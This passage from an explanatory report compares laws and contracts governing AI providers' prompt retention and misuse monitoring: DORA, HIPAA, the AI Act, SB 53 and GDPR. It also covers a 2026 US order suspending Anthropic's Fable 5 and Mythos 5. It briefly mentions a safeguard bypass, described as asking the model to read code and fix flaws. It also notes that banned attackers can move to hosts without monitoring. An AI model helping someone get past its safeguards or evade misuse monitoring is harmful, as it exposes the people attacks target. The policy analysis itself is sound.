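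HIPAA does not require zero data retention (ZDR), and a hospital may let a provider store prompts for a month under a suitable agreement. Some warnings about Anthropic's 30-day retention rule made this unclear. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) cites HIPAA, attorney-client privilege and financial confidentiality as reasons why the difference between 30 days and no storage was "critically important". Its argument is stronger on lawyers' professional duties, which include understanding the risks of the technology they use.

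### Banks and their technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It aims to stop a supplier's failure from disrupting the financial system. Among other things, Article 30 requires a financial firm's contracts with technology suppliers to state where the supplier will process data, and to oblige the supplier to give advance notice if that changes and to help when an incident occurs. The contract must also ensure that the firm can get its data back if the supplier becomes insolvent.

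The requirements are stricter if the service supports a critical or important function. The firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator must then have unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the contract must include a plan for leaving the supplier. OpenAI's standard DPA, which allows an audit only where data protection law requires one, would not meet the audit requirement. The Frankfurt bank would need additional terms if it used AI for a critical function and bought directly from OpenAI.

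DORA therefore gives banks a legal reason to demand contract terms they might otherwise fail to obtain. It does not require the AI supplier to look for misuse of the model, and it sets no retention period for prompts. An inspector could examine whether the supplier was secure and reliable, and might learn about its abuse monitoring in the process. National regulators can penalise the bank for a deficient contract. European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical and impose daily penalty payments if it refuses to cooperate.

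### Statutes and contracts compared

| Law or document | Requires monitoring of prompts? | Effect on storage | Access for outsiders | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Not expressly; the Code gives it as an example | Incident records for five years under the Code; no period for ordinary prompts | AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Requires monitoring of how the system performs | Event logs for at least six months | National authorities or the AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
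| California's Senate Bill 53 | No | None for ordinary prompts | State authorities receive incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | None for ordinary prompts | State authorities receive incident reports | Civil penalties |
| GDPR | No | Only as long as the purpose requires | Data protection authorities; people can request their own data | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
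| DORA | No | No set period; the firm must be able to recover its data | The firm, its auditors and its regulators | National penalties; daily payments for critical suppliers |
| HIPAA agreement | Requires records of activity in systems with patient data | Return or destruction at the end, if feasible | Federal health department | Civil and criminal penalties |
| US child abuse reporting law | No, but known material must go in a report | Reported material for one year | National reporting centre, then police | Up to $1 million |
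| Standard DPA | No | Deletion when the contract ends, with exceptions | The customer, through limited audits | Contract claims, usually capped |
| Retention terms | No, but they limit what monitoring can examine | From no storage to about 30 days; longer for flagged content | The provider's reviewers and contractors, in some cases | Contract claims, usually capped |

Penalties under the AI Act and under customer contracts differ more than the duties do. A provider that broke the Act could lose hundreds of millions of euros, while one that broke a retention promise to a small customer might owe a year's fees. But the customer can cite a fixed number of days, whereas the AI Office would have to show that a mitigation was not "appropriate". The Act's vaguer duty may therefore influence a provider less than the size of the fine suggests, at least until the first decisions show how the AI Office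 interprets it.

### The order that disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments can also override contracts without using any of these laws. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

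Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, although the government's order covered only some users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this was necessary to ensure compliance. The company probably could not reliably tell which users were American. A bank may hold one account for thousands of employees, and Anthropic may not know who a software company's customers are.

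The legal basis is uncertain because the government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters for chip exports to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

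Anthropic understood the concern to be about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which it said amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that other public models could do the same. It also defended itself by citing its 30-day retention rule, then three days old, because stored data let it study and stop such bypasses. A provider can therefore have a political reason to keep prompts as well as a technical one. But there is no public sign that the government had asked for retention, and the rule did not prevent the order.

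Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, and Lutkus notes that the 30-day rule still applied. The order had cut off the access customers were paying for but left the data terms unchanged. Customers whose products stopped working for 19 days probably had little claim against Anthropic, which provides its services "as is".

The order took effect within hours, faster than any statute or contract negotiation could, but it had serious weaknesses as safety regulation because customers and competitors could not read it or learn what would satisfy the government. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have since drafted a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and a federal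 power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws. If Congress passed it in that form, much of Senate Bill 53 and the RAISE Act could lose its effect.

### Where the law writes the contract

Many of the protections in AI contracts exist because laws such as Article 28, HIPAA or DORA require them, and in the Microsoft 365 case a regulator also had to enforce the requirements.

From December 2027, the AI Act will require another contract. The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its AI model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the act. A software company that sells a credit-scoring tool could use this contract to obtain details that a standard DPA does not cover, such as how the model fails.

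Statutes can also override contract clauses. Under Senate Bill 53, a developer may not use a contract to stop employees who handle safety incidents from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. A covered employee who believed a new retention setting had created such a danger could tell the attorney general, even if a confidentiality agreement prohibited it.

Sometimes the wording of a contract determines whether a legal duty applies. If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the AI Act normally requires the original provider to cooperate and hand over documentation, unless the provider clearly specified that nobody should make that change. Senate Bill 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so the federal government could weaken a state safety rule by signing a contract, without passing a law.

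### Where contracts go further

Contracts protect business secrets much better than these statutes do, because the providers' confidentiality clauses and training bans also cover content without personal data. Zero data retention (ZDR) is also stricter than the GDPR, which would usually allow brief storage for a good reason.

Contracts can also set stricter deadlines than the law does. Anthropic promises to report a data breach within 48 hours, whereas the GDPR requires a processor to report one "without undue delay" and HIPAA allows a business associate up to 60 days.

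Providers also monitor more than the law clearly demands. Their usage policies forbid many acts, such as ordinary fraud, that would never count as a systemic or catastrophic risk, and their classifiers run whether or not a statute applies. The addendum for OpenAI's FedRAMP customers contains a more specific duty to watch for misuse than Senate Bill 53 does. But a provider can revise its policy or stop offering a setting, while a legal duty would remain until a legislature or regulator changed it.

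### What neither law nor contract covers

No statute or standard contract sets a minimum accuracy for misuse detection. The Code's requirement of robust mitigations comes closest, but a provider that caught half of all attacks and one that caught nearly all could both call their systems appropriate. Regulators could ask for detection rates, broken down by retention setting, before deciding whether to set a minimum.

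The victim of an attack has few rights under either system. Incident reports go to public authorities, which may or may not warn the hospital. The hospital can't demand the attacker's prompts under the AI Act, Senate Bill 53 or the RAISE Act, but it could sue and ask a court for the records, if the provider still had them.

The company responsible for a model can also lack the evidence it needs. When Amazon runs Claude on its own servers, Anthropic remains the model's developer and has the AI Act's duties for systemic risk, but Amazon holds the prompts. The Code encourages developers to cooperate with the companies that distribute their models, and suggests agreements to share information about risks. The public rules therefore depend on another private contract, and the Code does not set that contract's terms on logs.

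Companies that only host models may have none of these duties, because the rules for systemic risk apply to whoever develops a model or substantially changes it. A small host that runs someone else's downloadable model has no comparable duty to look for misuse. An attacker banned by OpenAI or Anthropic can move to such a host, where the only limits on monitoring and retention may be the host's own.
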